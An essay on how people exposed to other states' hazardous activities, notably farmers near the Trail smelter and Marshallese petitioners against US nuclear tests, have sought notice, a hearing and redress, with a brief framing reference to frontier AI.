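# How distant populations exposed to other countries' technological risks have been heard, and what this suggests for AI

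## Who bears the risk, who decides, and what it means to have a say

A government that approves a reactor or tests a bomb can put people at risk who live beyond its borders, or who live under its rule without a vote. The problem is older than nuclear power. In the mid-1920s a Canadian company raised two stacks to 409 feet at its smelter in Trail, British Columbia, and began smelting far more zinc and lead. The American border was seven miles away, and the wind generally blew down the valley towards it. By 1930 the plant gave off at least 300 tons of sulphur a day. About 600 people lived on farms across the border in northern Washington State. They had no vote in Canada, and the fumes were damaging their land. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the record of the arbitration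 that eventually followed.

Stroh and the neighbouring farmers were an exposed population, meaning people whom a technology already harms or would harm if something went wrong. Canada was the deciding state, the country whose government carries out or permits the risky activity, or which hosts the company that carries it out.

Larger cases came after 1945. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan, and France in the Sahara and then in French Polynesia. Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. European governments have quarrelled over reactors near their borders, and Japan's neighbours have quarrelled with it over the release of treated water from Fukushima. The same issue now arises with frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly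 in the United States and China.

The two terms do not always refer to two different countries. American and Soviet tests also dropped fallout on American and Soviet citizens. The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a trust territory under United Nations supervision, so the Marshallese lived under the government that exposed them. Bhopal is also hard to classify, because India permitted the plant but an American company controlled it. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that this case influenced years of United Nations debate on liability. Developing countries did not see why a host government should be liable for risks that only the foreign company understood.

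### Five questions to put to each case

"Having a say" can mean anything from a vote to a letter that nobody answers. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, gives the basic reason people want one: without it they are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control. To compare cases, though, the idea needs breaking up:

1. Did anyone tell the exposed people beforehand?
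2. Could they check the facts, or did they have to take the deciding state's word?
3. Could they put their case to those who decided?
4. Did it change the decision?
5. Could they get redress for harm?

These five questions are a way to compare very different cases. No treaty or court sets them as a test, and someone else might reasonably divide the subject differently.

These questions are kept apart because their answers often differ, as they did in Washington State. In 1925 no general rule of international law required Canada to warn anyone across the border about taller stacks. But the farmers' side did well on the facts. Both governments installed automatic sulphur dioxide recorders, and the arbitrators relied heavily on the readings from 1931 to 1937. The farmers also got a hearing in October 1928, when a joint American and Canadian commission came to Northport, the nearest American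 town of any size, to take evidence and listen to interested parties. In 1931 the commission put the damage at $350,000, and Canada later agreed to pay that sum.

It is hard to tell whether all this changed the company's conduct. The smelter installed new equipment to turn sulphur into acid, and its emissions fell from about 10,000 tons a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932. But the arbitrators attributed part of the fall to the economic slump, and by 1935 emissions had doubled to 6,800. The same difficulty arises in almost every case where a deciding state backs down, because the state usually had other reasons to do so.

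### Who speaks for exposed people

Sometimes exposed people speak for themselves. Stroh and other farmers dealt directly with the smelter company, which investigated, concluded that it had done damage, and paid some of them over about two years. In 1954, the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations against nuclear tests.

They can also act through a campaign group. In August 1928 the Washington farmers formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members promised not to settle without the written consent of a majority of its directors. Individual settlements then stopped. The members gave up quick payments so that they could bargain together.

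The government of the people affected may take up their complaint, as the United States did in June 1927. This put far more pressure on Canada than a farmers' association could, but it also changed what the claim was about. The United States presented the arbitrators with a single claim for damage to national territory rather than separate claims by individual owners. Residents had said the fumes harmed their health, but their government sought no compensation for that.

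Courts may also hear from the people affected. The Trail tribunal spent the first week of July 1937 travelling over the affected land and inspecting the smelter, then heard evidence in Spokane for three weeks. It could receive evidence from interested parties as well as from the two governments, but it stressed that it was not there to rule on individuals' claims. It existed only because both governments had signed a treaty creating it.

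The remaining possibility is that another government speaks up. In May 2026 the General Assembly passed a resolution, drawn up by Vanuatu and several other countries, backing a ruling on climate change by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court. UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) gives the vote as 141 to 8, with the United States and Russia among those against. Vanuatu is a Pacific island state in great danger from climate change, so it was arguing for itself as well as for others in the same position. People elsewhere may gain from such advocacy, but they did not choose the advocate and cannot dismiss it.

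### Should everyone affected have a part in the decision?

All this rests on a view about democracy that philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. They credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö considers it the natural principle to adopt if democracy is a way of adding up people's interests.

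Dahl also saw problems with it. Even within one city, schools and zoning affect different people, so each decision would need its own electorate. Those with more at stake might deserve more votes. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because American politics affected them so profoundly.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the conclusion that Dahl found troubling. In a 2007 article, he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. The electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, because who is actually affected depends on the outcome, which nobody knows until the vote is over. For most large decisions, that is nearly everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that, although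 Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, a principle that includes everyone can no longer determine who votes on what.

Frederick Whelan raised a deeper version of this worry in 1983, arguing that democracy cannot settle its own membership. Choosing the voters by a vote requires first deciding who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooks a distinction between democracy as a method of deciding and democracy as an ideal. Although a voting procedure cannot pick its own voters, we can still use an ideal of political equality to judge who ought to have a vote. That seems right, but it leaves a practical obstacle. As Goodin observes of nineteenth-century Britain in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, people who already have the vote tend to resist sharing it, because each new voter reduces the weight of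 their own vote.

A wider vote might not help small exposed populations, and this further difficulty may be the most serious one. If everyone with an interest in the Trail smelter had voted on its future, its workers, shareholders and customers would very probably have outnumbered the farmers. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, the political philosopher Anna Stilz argues more generally that minorities can lack the votes to defend their interests however inclusive the procedure. Stilz also warns that giving outsiders influence can undermine a community's ability to govern itself. On this view, exposed people need rights that hold however a vote turns out.

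Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* discusses two rivals to the all-affected principle. One gives a say to those subject to a decision, and the other to those who share national, social or cultural ties. The Washington farmers were affected by Canadian decisions without being subject to Canadian rule. The Marshallese were both affected by American decisions and subject to American rule, so someone who rejects the all-affected principle can still hold that the United States owed them a say in the decision to test.

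The principle can also mean something weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray list other kinds of influence, such as the standing to speak before a council, or a legal duty on decision makers to examine how their plans affect others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire, which signals that something may be wrong and deserves a closer look when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. The five questions rely only on this modest use. One can think that someone should have warned the farmers and paid for the damage without believing that Stroh should have voted in Canadian elections.

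### What the law requires, and to whom

The Trail arbitrators knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution. They drew on disputes between American states, and in 1941 they held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. The rule applied only if the case was of serious consequence and the evidence was clear and convincing. The tribunal therefore held Canada responsible for the operation of a smelter it did not own, and put the plant under lasting emission controls.

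A ruling of that kind helps people who can already prove serious harm. Later law tries to prevent the harm through a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause serious harm in other states. The fullest statement of this duty is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by the United Nations' body of legal experts. The required care rises with the danger, so a very hazardous activity calls for much stricter rules and closer policing than an ordinary factory. But a state that takes all appropriate measures has met the duty even if the harm happens anyway. When pollution from the Swiss chemical firm Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had not met this duty because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry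 adequately.

Principle 19 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the plainest statement of the duty to warn other countries in advance. It requires states to give "prior and timely notification" of activities that may do significant environmental harm across a border, to supply relevant information, and to consult early and in good faith. Pemmaraju links this wording to the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the two nuclear treaties that followed. The declaration is not a treaty, and detailed procedures came through agreements such as the Espoo Convention, which governs how countries consult their neighbours about risky projects.

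The Commission's articles require consultation but give a state at risk no veto, and a 2010 judgment of the International Court of Justice shows how limited the remedy can be when a state is not consulted. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to inform and consult Argentina before authorising pulp mills on the river they share. But it found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution, and it held that declaring Uruguay's failure to inform and consult was a sufficient remedy. Argentina therefore succeeded on the first of the five questions but gained nothing on the fourth.

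States owe all these duties to other states. Principle 19 calls for notifying "potentially affected States", whose governments may or may not pass the warning on. Principle 10 of the same declaration promises individuals access to information, a chance to take part in decisions and a route to the courts, but it places the first two at "the national level". Neither principle directly protects someone who lives across the border from a dangerous plant.

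The Trail money also went to a government. The joint commission had recommended a trust fund for the people harmed by the fumes, but the treaty of 1935 required only that Canada pay the United States Treasury. One of the American judgments on which the arbitrators relied went further in treating the injury as legally the state's. Georgia had sued over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee, and the Supreme Court left it to Georgia to judge whether its claim did its own citizens more harm than good.

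Two of the Commission's 2001 articles do deal with people as well as governments. Under Article 13, states should inform the public at risk, including foreigners, and find out their views, though a state may pass the information through the other government and may withhold national security and industrial secrets. Article 15 forbids a state to close its courts to victims because they are foreign or because the harm happened abroad. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had already gone further in 1974, when they agreed that a resident of one country could challenge a polluting activity before the courts or authorities of another on the same terms as a local resident.

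Such arrangements remain unusual. As of July 2015, the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on the articles. Pemmaraju argues, however, that courts have since confirmed the articles' main duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", such as fumes or fallout. Pemmaraju reports proposals to extend the same duties to cyberattacks, and covering much of the harm people fear from AI would require a similar extension.

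According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court's climate opinion of July 2025 held that states owe the duty to prevent significant harm from greenhouse gases to the international community as a whole, so a government can now object to a breach without first showing that its own country has suffered. The question put to the Court, reprinted with the opinion in United Nations (2025), asked about "peoples and individuals" separately from injured states. But the opinion is advisory, and only states can bring a dispute before the Court, so people who want to rely on the duty there still need a government willing to act.

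## The Marshallese petitions to the United Nations against nuclear tests

The Marshall Islands are low coral atolls in the Pacific, where about 11,000 people lived in the mid-1950s. Japan had governed the islands for about thirty years when American forces captured them in the Second World War. In April 1947 the UN Security Council (1947) approved the agreement that made them part of an American trust territory. The Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories, accepted petitions from their inhabitants. The Marshallese could therefore complain to an international body about the government that ruled them, whereas the farmers near the Trail smelter had needed their own government to take up their complaint.

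The trusteeship agreement gave the United States two duties that later conflicted: to protect the inhabitants' health and rights, and to ensure that the territory played its part in maintaining international peace and security. The Security Council also designated the territory a "strategic area", which let the United States close parts of it for security reasons.

The first removals came before the agreement. On 24 January 1946 the American government chose Bikini Atoll as its test site, and it asked the Bikinians to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". According to the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), 167 people left on 7 March for Rongerik Atoll, where they reportedly starved. In 1948 the United States moved them to Kwajalein and then to Kili, a small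 island with no lagoon to fish in and no protective reef. That year it also opened a second test site at Enewetak and sent its residents to Ujelang.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo at Bikini, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb and the largest it ever tested. Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools for the Marshalls, was on a ship at Kwajalein when the flash lit the sky and the ship shook. The ship reached Utrik Atoll the next day, and people paddled out in canoes to ask whether there was a war on. Heine told this to Bill Waugh, an Associated Press correspondent who visited the islands that May. Southwick (1954), in *A.P. Story on Marshallese Natives*, circulated Waugh's articles for review inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons.

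Waugh blamed the accident on an unexpectedly large explosion and a sudden shift in high-altitude winds. Fallout blew towards Rongelap, Ailinginae, Utrik, Ailuk and other inhabited atolls. Children played in debris that looked like snow, and people on Rongelap drank water that radioactive dust had settled in. The United States did not evacuate Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik for two to three days. Waugh counted 82 evacuees from Rongelap and 154 from Utrik. People from both atolls suffered burns, nausea, hair loss and lowered blood counts.

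The question at Utrik about a war suggests that people there knew little beforehand. Maynard Neas, the acting American administrator of the district, told Waugh that the test officials should have given the islanders adequate and timely information so they could protect themselves, but that to his knowledge they had not.

The United States never evacuated Ailuk. According to an American military history cited by OHCHR, officials knew that people who stayed would receive radiation above the permissible limits. The recorded reason for leaving them there is that "the effort required" seemed "too great" compared with the potential health risks, which the officials themselves did not face.

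### The petition of 20 April 1954

Heine began to think about a protest on the voyage back to Majuro, the atoll where the district administration was based. The other main drafter was Atlan Anien, a teacher and the speaker of the islands' Assembly. The two worked on the text every day for nearly a month, collecting ideas from other Marshallese and reading United Nations pamphlets to see how earlier petitions were worded. Heine thought the draft repeated the word "danger" too often, looked through a dictionary and chose "lethal". The two men hid the plan from American officials they liked, to keep those officials out of trouble.

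Sources disagree about the date of the petition. It is dated 20 April 1954, and Heine posted it on 22 April, when a plane was due. The Secretary-General sent a copy to the American government on 5 May. The United Nations circulated it on 6 May, which OHCHR mistakenly gives as the date the Marshallese submitted it.

The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) reproduces the text and the main signatures. Eleven of the names are those of members of the Hold-Over Committee, which acted for the Marshallese Congress between sessions. They include a district judge, a magistrate, a medical practitioner, several businessmen and teachers, and Heine. Relatives signed for some of them. Another hundred citizens signed, and the petitioners offered to supply more names, though collecting them by ship would have taken about three months. The signers were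 leading islanders, some of them chiefs, and nobody had polled the atolls, but it is hard to see how anyone could have obtained a wider mandate in the seven weeks after Bravo.

The petitioners began by asking the United Nations not to mistake their complaint for a rejection of American rule. They wrote that, apart from this complaint, they had found the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". The compliment was probably sincere, since Heine recalled that the Japanese had killed many Marshallese towards the end of their rule. It also made the petition harder to dismiss as propaganda. Waugh found that the drafters were well aware it might give the Soviet Union political ammunition.

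The petitioners then described the injuries at Rongelap and Utrik, but gave more space to land. Japan had taken the best parts of six atolls for fortifications, and only one island had gone back to its owners. The American military was keeping Kwajalein Island. The United States had taken Bikini and Enewetak for the tests, and now Rongelap and Utrik were radioactive. The petitioners wrote that land was "the very life of the people" and that everyone was asking, "Where next?"

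Their first request was that all experiments with lethal weapons in the area cease immediately. They added four more in case the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of everyone in the world and could not take place anywhere else:

- that the authorities take every possible precaution, and move people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion;
- that they teach everyone in the area how to stay safe, since the people of Rongelap would have avoided much danger had they known not to drink the water;
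- that they set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and belongings if people had to move, so as not to repeat what had happened to the people of Bikini and Enewetak;
- that they train Marshallese medical practitioners and health aides to detect and avoid preventable dangers.

The fallback requests were deliberate. Heine told Waugh that the tests might have to continue and that the petition set out satisfactory alternatives if they did. The requests came with a demanding condition, that the tests benefit the whole world and not only American security. Still, the four requests let the United States agree with most of the petition while refusing its main request.

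### The American reply

Frank Midkiff, the American High Commissioner of the trust territory, flew in during May and suggested that the petitioners tell Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that they were sure everything necessary was being done for their welfare. Heine said that they would send Lodge a polite answer, but nothing like the one Midkiff had suggested, adding, "We are not as naive as they think."

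In Washington, four government departments and agencies agreed on a draft reply, which survives in the State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954). The draft expressed regret for the injuries. It called the petitioners' requests "eminently reasonable" and accepted four of them, but gave no assurance that testing would stop. It also stated that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the health of the 236 people exposed. A day earlier, Donkin (1954), at the Atomic Energy Commission, had noticed that a draft statement did not answer the complaint about Bikini and Enewetak. The American mission issued a substantially revised reply on 14 May.

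OHCHR records that the United States exploded another bomb, Castle Nectar, in the week after the petition circulated. The Commission and the Defense Department had announced the end of the 1954 tests by 13 May. The Trusteeship Council did not debate the petition until July, so it could affect only later test series.

In July Mason Sears, the American representative on the Council, argued for continuing the tests. Sears, Midkiff and Heine (1954) each issued a statement through the American mission. Sears argued that nobody could reasonably want the Soviet Union to be the only country testing nuclear weapons. He said the United States had chosen the Marshalls after studying every alternative, and that no other place under its jurisdiction would have been less dangerous. He also pointed out that the first tests had taken place in 1946, so the Security Council knew what the United States was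 doing there when it designated the islands a strategic area the following year, with Soviet agreement. In the Council on 13 July he added that the United States could not stop while the Soviet Union continued, because it had to produce weapons for the defense of the free world.

This is a serious argument, and in 1954 many governments accepted it. But the rivalry with the Soviet Union at most meant that the United States needed to test somewhere. The choice of the Marshalls depended on a comparison of sites, and Sears gave the Council only the conclusion of that comparison. Some American scientists had also doubted that all the tests were needed. OHCHR cites a May 1946 letter in which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman that laboratory methods could yield more useful information than the first Bikini tests.

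The petition's first request was to stop the tests, but Sears said "the essence of their petition" was whether the authorities had taken due care of the islanders, not whether they had the right to test.

The Council also had little means of checking what Sears told it about the harm. In the debate on 13 July, recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands*, Sears assured members that everyone exposed was now restored to health. He also said that the tests had never seriously injured anyone and had destroyed nothing except two uninhabitable "sandpits". The Atomic Energy Commission later told a congressional committee chairman that it had given the State Department and the United Nations only a description of the effects, with no numerical radiation levels.

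### Dwight Heine at the United Nations

The United States had sent two Marshallese to the United Nations in 1953, but in May 1954 Heine told Waugh that the State Department claimed to have no money for such a trip. By July the department had changed its mind. Heine travelled to New York as its guest and as an adviser to the American delegation, and the press release described him as both an adviser and the petitioners' spokesman.

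John Bugher, director of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology and medicine division, was on the same delegation. In *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council*, Bugher (1954) reported that Sears told the Council Heine was free to give his own opinions and was on the delegation only because there was no other way to pay for his transport. On 9 July, the Council's committee on petitions considered the petition and invited Heine to the table as the petitioner. The Indian, Soviet and Syrian delegates then questioned him at length. Bugher, who was not a neutral observer, called their questions propaganda statements.

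Heine's own statement was milder than the petition. He said the Marshallese had asked the United Nations to stop the experiments or, if that was impossible, "to be a little more careful". He had noticed that New York banned fireworks on the Fourth of July, and he called the hydrogen bomb a "super-fire-cracker" that needed "super-safety rules". He expressed great faith in the American sense of justice.

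An American official at the meetings praised Heine as an effective spokesman for the islanders, for the American administration and for the "free world", according to a report quoted in a footnote to Gerig's memorandum in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. Heine still pressed the islanders' complaint. He had refused to soften the petition in May, in New York he repeated its request to stop the tests, and he signed a second petition two years later. But the Marshallese were able to put their case in person only because the government he was complaining about chose to bring him.

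### Three draft resolutions

Members of the Council proposed three responses. The Soviet Union wanted to call on the United States to stop testing in the territory. India wanted the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, and wanted the United States to suspend them until the Court answered. Britain, France and Belgium proposed letting the tests continue with stricter precautions. Gerig, who headed the State Department's office for dependent territories, recorded the votes.

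| Draft | Committee on petitions (for, against, abstaining) | Full Council (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: stop the tests | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 2 |
| India: ask the World Court, and suspend tests meanwhile | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 7, 3 |
| Britain, France and Belgium: continue with precautions | 3, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |

The full Council's vote counts on India's draft are for its two main paragraphs. The rest of the draft also failed, by 7 votes to 3. El Salvador and Haiti, which had abstained on India's proposal, voted for the three-power draft, along with Australia, Belgium, China, France, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. India, Syria and the Soviet Union voted against it. The petitioners had no vote. The United States voted on the complaint against it, but its vote did not decide the result.

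The Trusteeship Council adopted the three-power draft as resolution 1082 on 15 July 1954 (UN Trusteeship Council, *Petition from the Marshallese people*, 1954). According to a British minister's summary to Parliament (Hansard, 1954), the resolution said that if the United States considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take precautions to ensure that no inhabitants were "again endangered", including the precautions the petitioners had requested. The petitioners had made their fallback requests conditional on the tests being necessary for everyone in the world, but the resolution let the United States decide whether its own tests were necessary. A week after the resolution was adopted, Sears wrote to the Secretary of State that the Council had "tacitly" approved the tests.

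The Soviet delegate had made the harshest speech, accusing the United States of driving people from their land and leaving the Bikinians to starve. Some of this matched what the Bikinians said. But the Soviet Union was also testing hydrogen weapons, as Sears pointed out, and only the Soviet Union voted for its draft. India also had a wider aim, a worldwide halt to nuclear tests. The Marshallese had chosen neither country to speak for them.

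### Why the United States wanted to avoid the World Court

India's proposal threatened the American position more than the Soviet draft did, because it raised a legal question on which the United States might lose. The proposal's supporters argued that the right to set land aside for security did not cover atomic explosions, and that testing was incompatible with the duty to protect the inhabitants' health and resources. Syria's delegate thought an opinion from the Court would not rest purely on political motives.

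American officials replied that the agreement required the territory to contribute to international peace and security, and that any government may take land for the general good. Bugher suggested to Sears the further argument that a test site was an integral part of a military system. On this view, the United States still had to protect health while testing, but that duty was not a reason to stop the tests.

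In public the United States maintained that the law was clear and that there was no need to refer the question to the Court. In private it was less confident. The State Department's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, a position paper for American delegates, concluded that it was "to our best interest to keep the question off the ICJ docket". The department could not predict how the Court would rule and feared that political factors might influence the judges. It also did not want the United States to be seen defying "even an advisory opinion", and it wanted the publicity to end as soon as possible.

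The department therefore asked friendly governments for support and told its delegates to insist on a two-thirds majority. India missed the August deadline for adding the matter to the General Assembly's agenda as a separate item, and the Assembly did not take it up that session. India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, revived the idea in March 1956. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *India Questions Legality Of U.S. H-Bomb Tests*, he wanted the Court to say whether the trusteeship agreement included "the right to destroy trust property". The Court never received the question. An opinion would not have bound the United States, but the position paper suggests that it was the only United Nations outcome that might have made testing in the islands politically difficult.

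### The second petition

By early 1956 the Marshallese had official notice that the United States would soon test again. On 8 March the Hold-Over Committee raised the matter with a United Nations mission visiting Majuro. The committee put its views in writing the next day, and the mission's chairman forwarded them on 11 March. McCool (1956) circulated the text and a draft of the American reply within the Atomic Energy Commission in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*.

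The new petition repeated the requests of 1954 and reviewed how the United States had responded. It had ignored the first request and was about to test again. It had met the fallback requests "to some degree". The Rongelap people had good housing and excellent medical care, but they were still living on the small island of Ejit, and their leaders believed that a long stay there was damaging their society. No one had compensated the owners of Bikini and Enewetak, although Midkiff had promised in July 1954 that the government would meet their just claims.

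In the reply, the United States said that nothing would please it more than to end the tests, but that this was "not yet possible". President Eisenhower had made the decision personally. The United States was seeking a disarmament agreement with safeguards that would make testing unnecessary, and until it had one it needed to deter Soviet aggression on behalf of all the free world. The reply then addressed the petitioners' own condition, declaring that further tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of all the people of the world.

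The reply gave much more detail about precautions than the Council had heard in 1954. The danger area contained no inhabited part of the trust territory, and ships and aircraft would patrol it before each test. More weather stations and new computers would improve the fallout forecasts, aircraft would track the radioactive clouds, and monitors with radios would be stationed on sixteen islands. The plans included evacuation if anything went wrong. Most of the bombs would be smaller than those of 1954.

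The petitioners had asked for everyone in the area to learn safety measures. The United States offered only emergency training for medical staff and radiation safety teams within easy reach, so people would still depend on someone else to tell them that the water was unsafe.

On 29 March 1956 the Council adopted resolution 1493 by 9 votes to 4, with India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria against and Guatemala not taking part. The resolution recommended all necessary precautions, urgent settlement of the Bikini and Enewetak land claims, and compensation for any new losses. Testing resumed that spring.

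### What the petitions changed

Neither petition changed the decision to test. Of the 67 tests the United States carried out in the islands between 1946 and 1958, about 50 (49 by OHCHR's count) came after the Marshallese had petitioned a second time for them to stop.

The petitions probably affected the precautions. The American reply of 1956 addressed each of the fallback requests, and the petitioners themselves acknowledged some improvement. The United States would surely have revised its procedures anyway, since Bravo had also exposed American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But letters from the summer of 1954 show that the United Nations mattered to American officials. Smith (1954), the acting Secretary of State, forwarded two of them to the Atomic Energy Commission. In one, Sears warned that after a second accident even the closest American allies might not support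 further tests. In the other, Lodge feared that Indian and Soviet delegates would be able to dismiss the promises to the Marshallese as "so much sound and fury signifying nothing".

Smith told the Commission to keep those promises promptly. The pressure produced little for the people who had lost the most. In March 1956, ten years after the 167 Bikinians left home, the United States admitted that it had not settled any land claims in the Marshall Islands. It had only recently agreed internally on the general terms for paying them.

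## Marshallese claims for redress since the tests

The United States stopped testing in the Marshall Islands in 1958. By then American scientists were studying the islanders to learn what fallout does to people, so later Marshallese claims concern the research as well as the bombs. Project 4.1 studied those exposed to the Castle Bravo test, and its official title began "Study of Response of Human Beings". A book cited by OHCHR and co-written by a member of the Marshall Islands' National Nuclear Commission describes researchers extracting teeth and bone marrow and injecting people with radioactive isotopes.

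In 1995 an American advisory committee on radiation experiments found that officials had apparently neither sought nor obtained Marshallese consent for tests and treatment, and it recommended an apology. The government apologised to American citizens who had been subjects of such experiments, but not to the Marshallese. In 2023 an American plan to compensate people for nuclear harm also left them out, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *Marshalls 'astounded' at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023).

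Marshallese officials make a graver charge, that the United States deliberately irradiated people to study them. The American government maintains that the exposure was an accident and blames the size of the explosion and a change in the wind. An American military history of Bravo, however, describes the bomb's yield as "not a total surprise" and finds that the change in the wind made no significant difference to the fallout on Rongelap and Utrik. These findings weaken both explanations but do not prove intent, since they are also consistent with recklessness. OHCHR proposes an inquiry to decide whether the exposure was accidental, negligent or intentional.

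In 1957 the United States deliberately returned the people of Rongelap to their atoll. It declared the atoll "perfectly safe for human habitation" and noted that their return would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". A year earlier Merril Eisenbud, head of health and safety at the Atomic Energy Commission, had reportedly told a committee that the islanders did not live as civilised Westerners do but were "more like us than mice". Officials may have sincerely believed that the remaining radiation was harmless, but they also wanted the data, and the islanders could not check their judgment.

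They lived there for 28 years. In 1985, worried about lingering radioactivity, they asked to leave, and they resettled on Kwajalein and Majuro atolls. Earlier, in 1968, the United States had announced that Bikini was habitable again, but only some Bikinians were willing to go back. Later examinations found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and in 1978 they had to leave for a second time.

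### The settlement of 1986

The Marshall Islands became independent under the Compact of Free Association with the United States, which took effect on 21 October 1986 and ended American administration under the trusteeship. In section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensation owed to Marshallese citizens for loss or damage from the tests.

Under a separate treaty, the *Section 177 Agreement*, the United States gave the Marshall Islands $150 million to create a fund, and the Marshall Islands accepted this as full settlement of all claims "past, present and future", including those of its citizens. The Marshallese could no longer sue the United States, its employees or its contractors over the tests. Lawyers call it espousal when a government takes over its citizens' claims and deals with them as its own. The American government had done much the same to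 pursue the claims of farmers near the Trail smelter, but a government can also use this power to give up its citizens' claims, as the Marshall Islands did.

In 1987 the Marshall Islands set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to assess claims and pay them from the fund. The Tribunal assessed more than $2.3 billion for personal injuries and for damage at Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik. It could not pay this in full, so it paid each claimant a proportion, and OHCHR reports that no claimant has received the full amount.

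If the Tribunal had spent the entire $150 million fund on the $2.3 billion in claims, it would have paid about 6.5 cents on the dollar. Investment income could add to the fund, but the money also had other uses. According to the text of the agreement printed in the Marshall Islands Journal, Rongelap's own distribution authority was to receive $37.5 million, a quarter of the original fund, in quarterly payments of $625,000 over 15 years.

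The Tribunal made no awards on claims that other atolls filed. The United States also recognises only the same four atolls as affected by the tests. Ailuk, which American officials decided not to evacuate after Bravo, is not among them. Yet the American National Cancer Institute reports that people on both the northern and southern atolls were exposed to fallout in varying doses, and that their cancer risk varied with the dose.

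### The American position

The United States regards the matter as settled. In 2022 it said it had provided about $850 million to affected communities, including payments made before the Compact. That is about 37 per cent of the $2.3 billion the Tribunal assessed, a much larger share than the fund alone covers. In 2024, however, American diplomats gave a figure of more than $600 million. According to Just Security's *A Human Rights Approach to Nuclear Regimes*, this covered direct settlement of claims, resettlement, rehabilitation of the atolls and health care for radiation-related illness. Much of this money was spent on useful things other than claimants' awards, so neither total shows how much of the Tribunal's assessment the United States has met.

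There is a reasonable case for the American position. The United States never promised to pay whatever a Marshallese tribunal might award. A fixed sum also benefited both governments, since the Marshallese did not have to prove in an American court that a particular bomb caused a particular cancer. And Marshallese voters approved the arrangements in a plebiscite.

OHCHR questions whether that approval was free and informed. The United States still governed the Marshall Islands when the two sides made the agreement, and controlled information that the Marshallese could not fully see. OHCHR points to the International Court of Justice's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. The Court doubted that there can be an international agreement when one party is under the other's authority. The Marshall Islands Journal's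 *Hilda pushes nuclear justice* reports that Hilda Heine, the Marshallese president, has asked what legal value there can be in "an agreement imposed by an administrator over its trust territory".

The plebiscite weakens the argument from American authority, but it does not answer the argument about information. Even people who vote freely can accept a bad bargain, because they cannot judge whether $150 million is enough if the other side holds the evidence of how much harm it did. The International Bar Association's *Human rights and nuclear legacy in the Marshall Islands webinar* shows that lawyers were still discussing possible legal action in 2026.

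### The courts and Congress

American courts have not decided whether the settlement was adequate. Marshallese plaintiffs brought several suits, some over lost property, and judges dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction because of the Section 177 agreement. OHCHR cites rulings from 1987 and 2009, the second against the people of Bikini.

The agreement did leave one way to ask for more money. Under its clause on changed circumstances, the Marshall Islands may submit a request to the United States Congress if three conditions hold:

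- loss or damage from the tests arises or comes to light after the agreement took effect;
- nobody had identified the injuries by then or could reasonably have done so;
- the injuries make the settlement manifestly inadequate.

Even then, the agreement does not commit Congress to provide any money. In effect, the clause gives the Marshallese only a right to ask Congress, and they cannot vote in congressional elections.

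The Marshall Islands submitted its petition on 11 September 2000, citing newly declassified information and advances in science. At the request of Congress, the State Department convened a working group, which concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the agreement's criteria. In 2024 OHCHR reported that Congress had not acted on the petition. No body independent of the American government had reviewed the working group's conclusion.

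### Why classified records still matter

The changed circumstances clause makes old documents legally important because a new claim depends on facts that nobody could reasonably have known in 1986. The American government holds most of the records where such facts might appear. The clause does not specify whose knowledge counts. If American officials knew of an injury in 1986 and kept it secret, one could argue either that someone had already identified it or that the Marshallese could not reasonably have done so.

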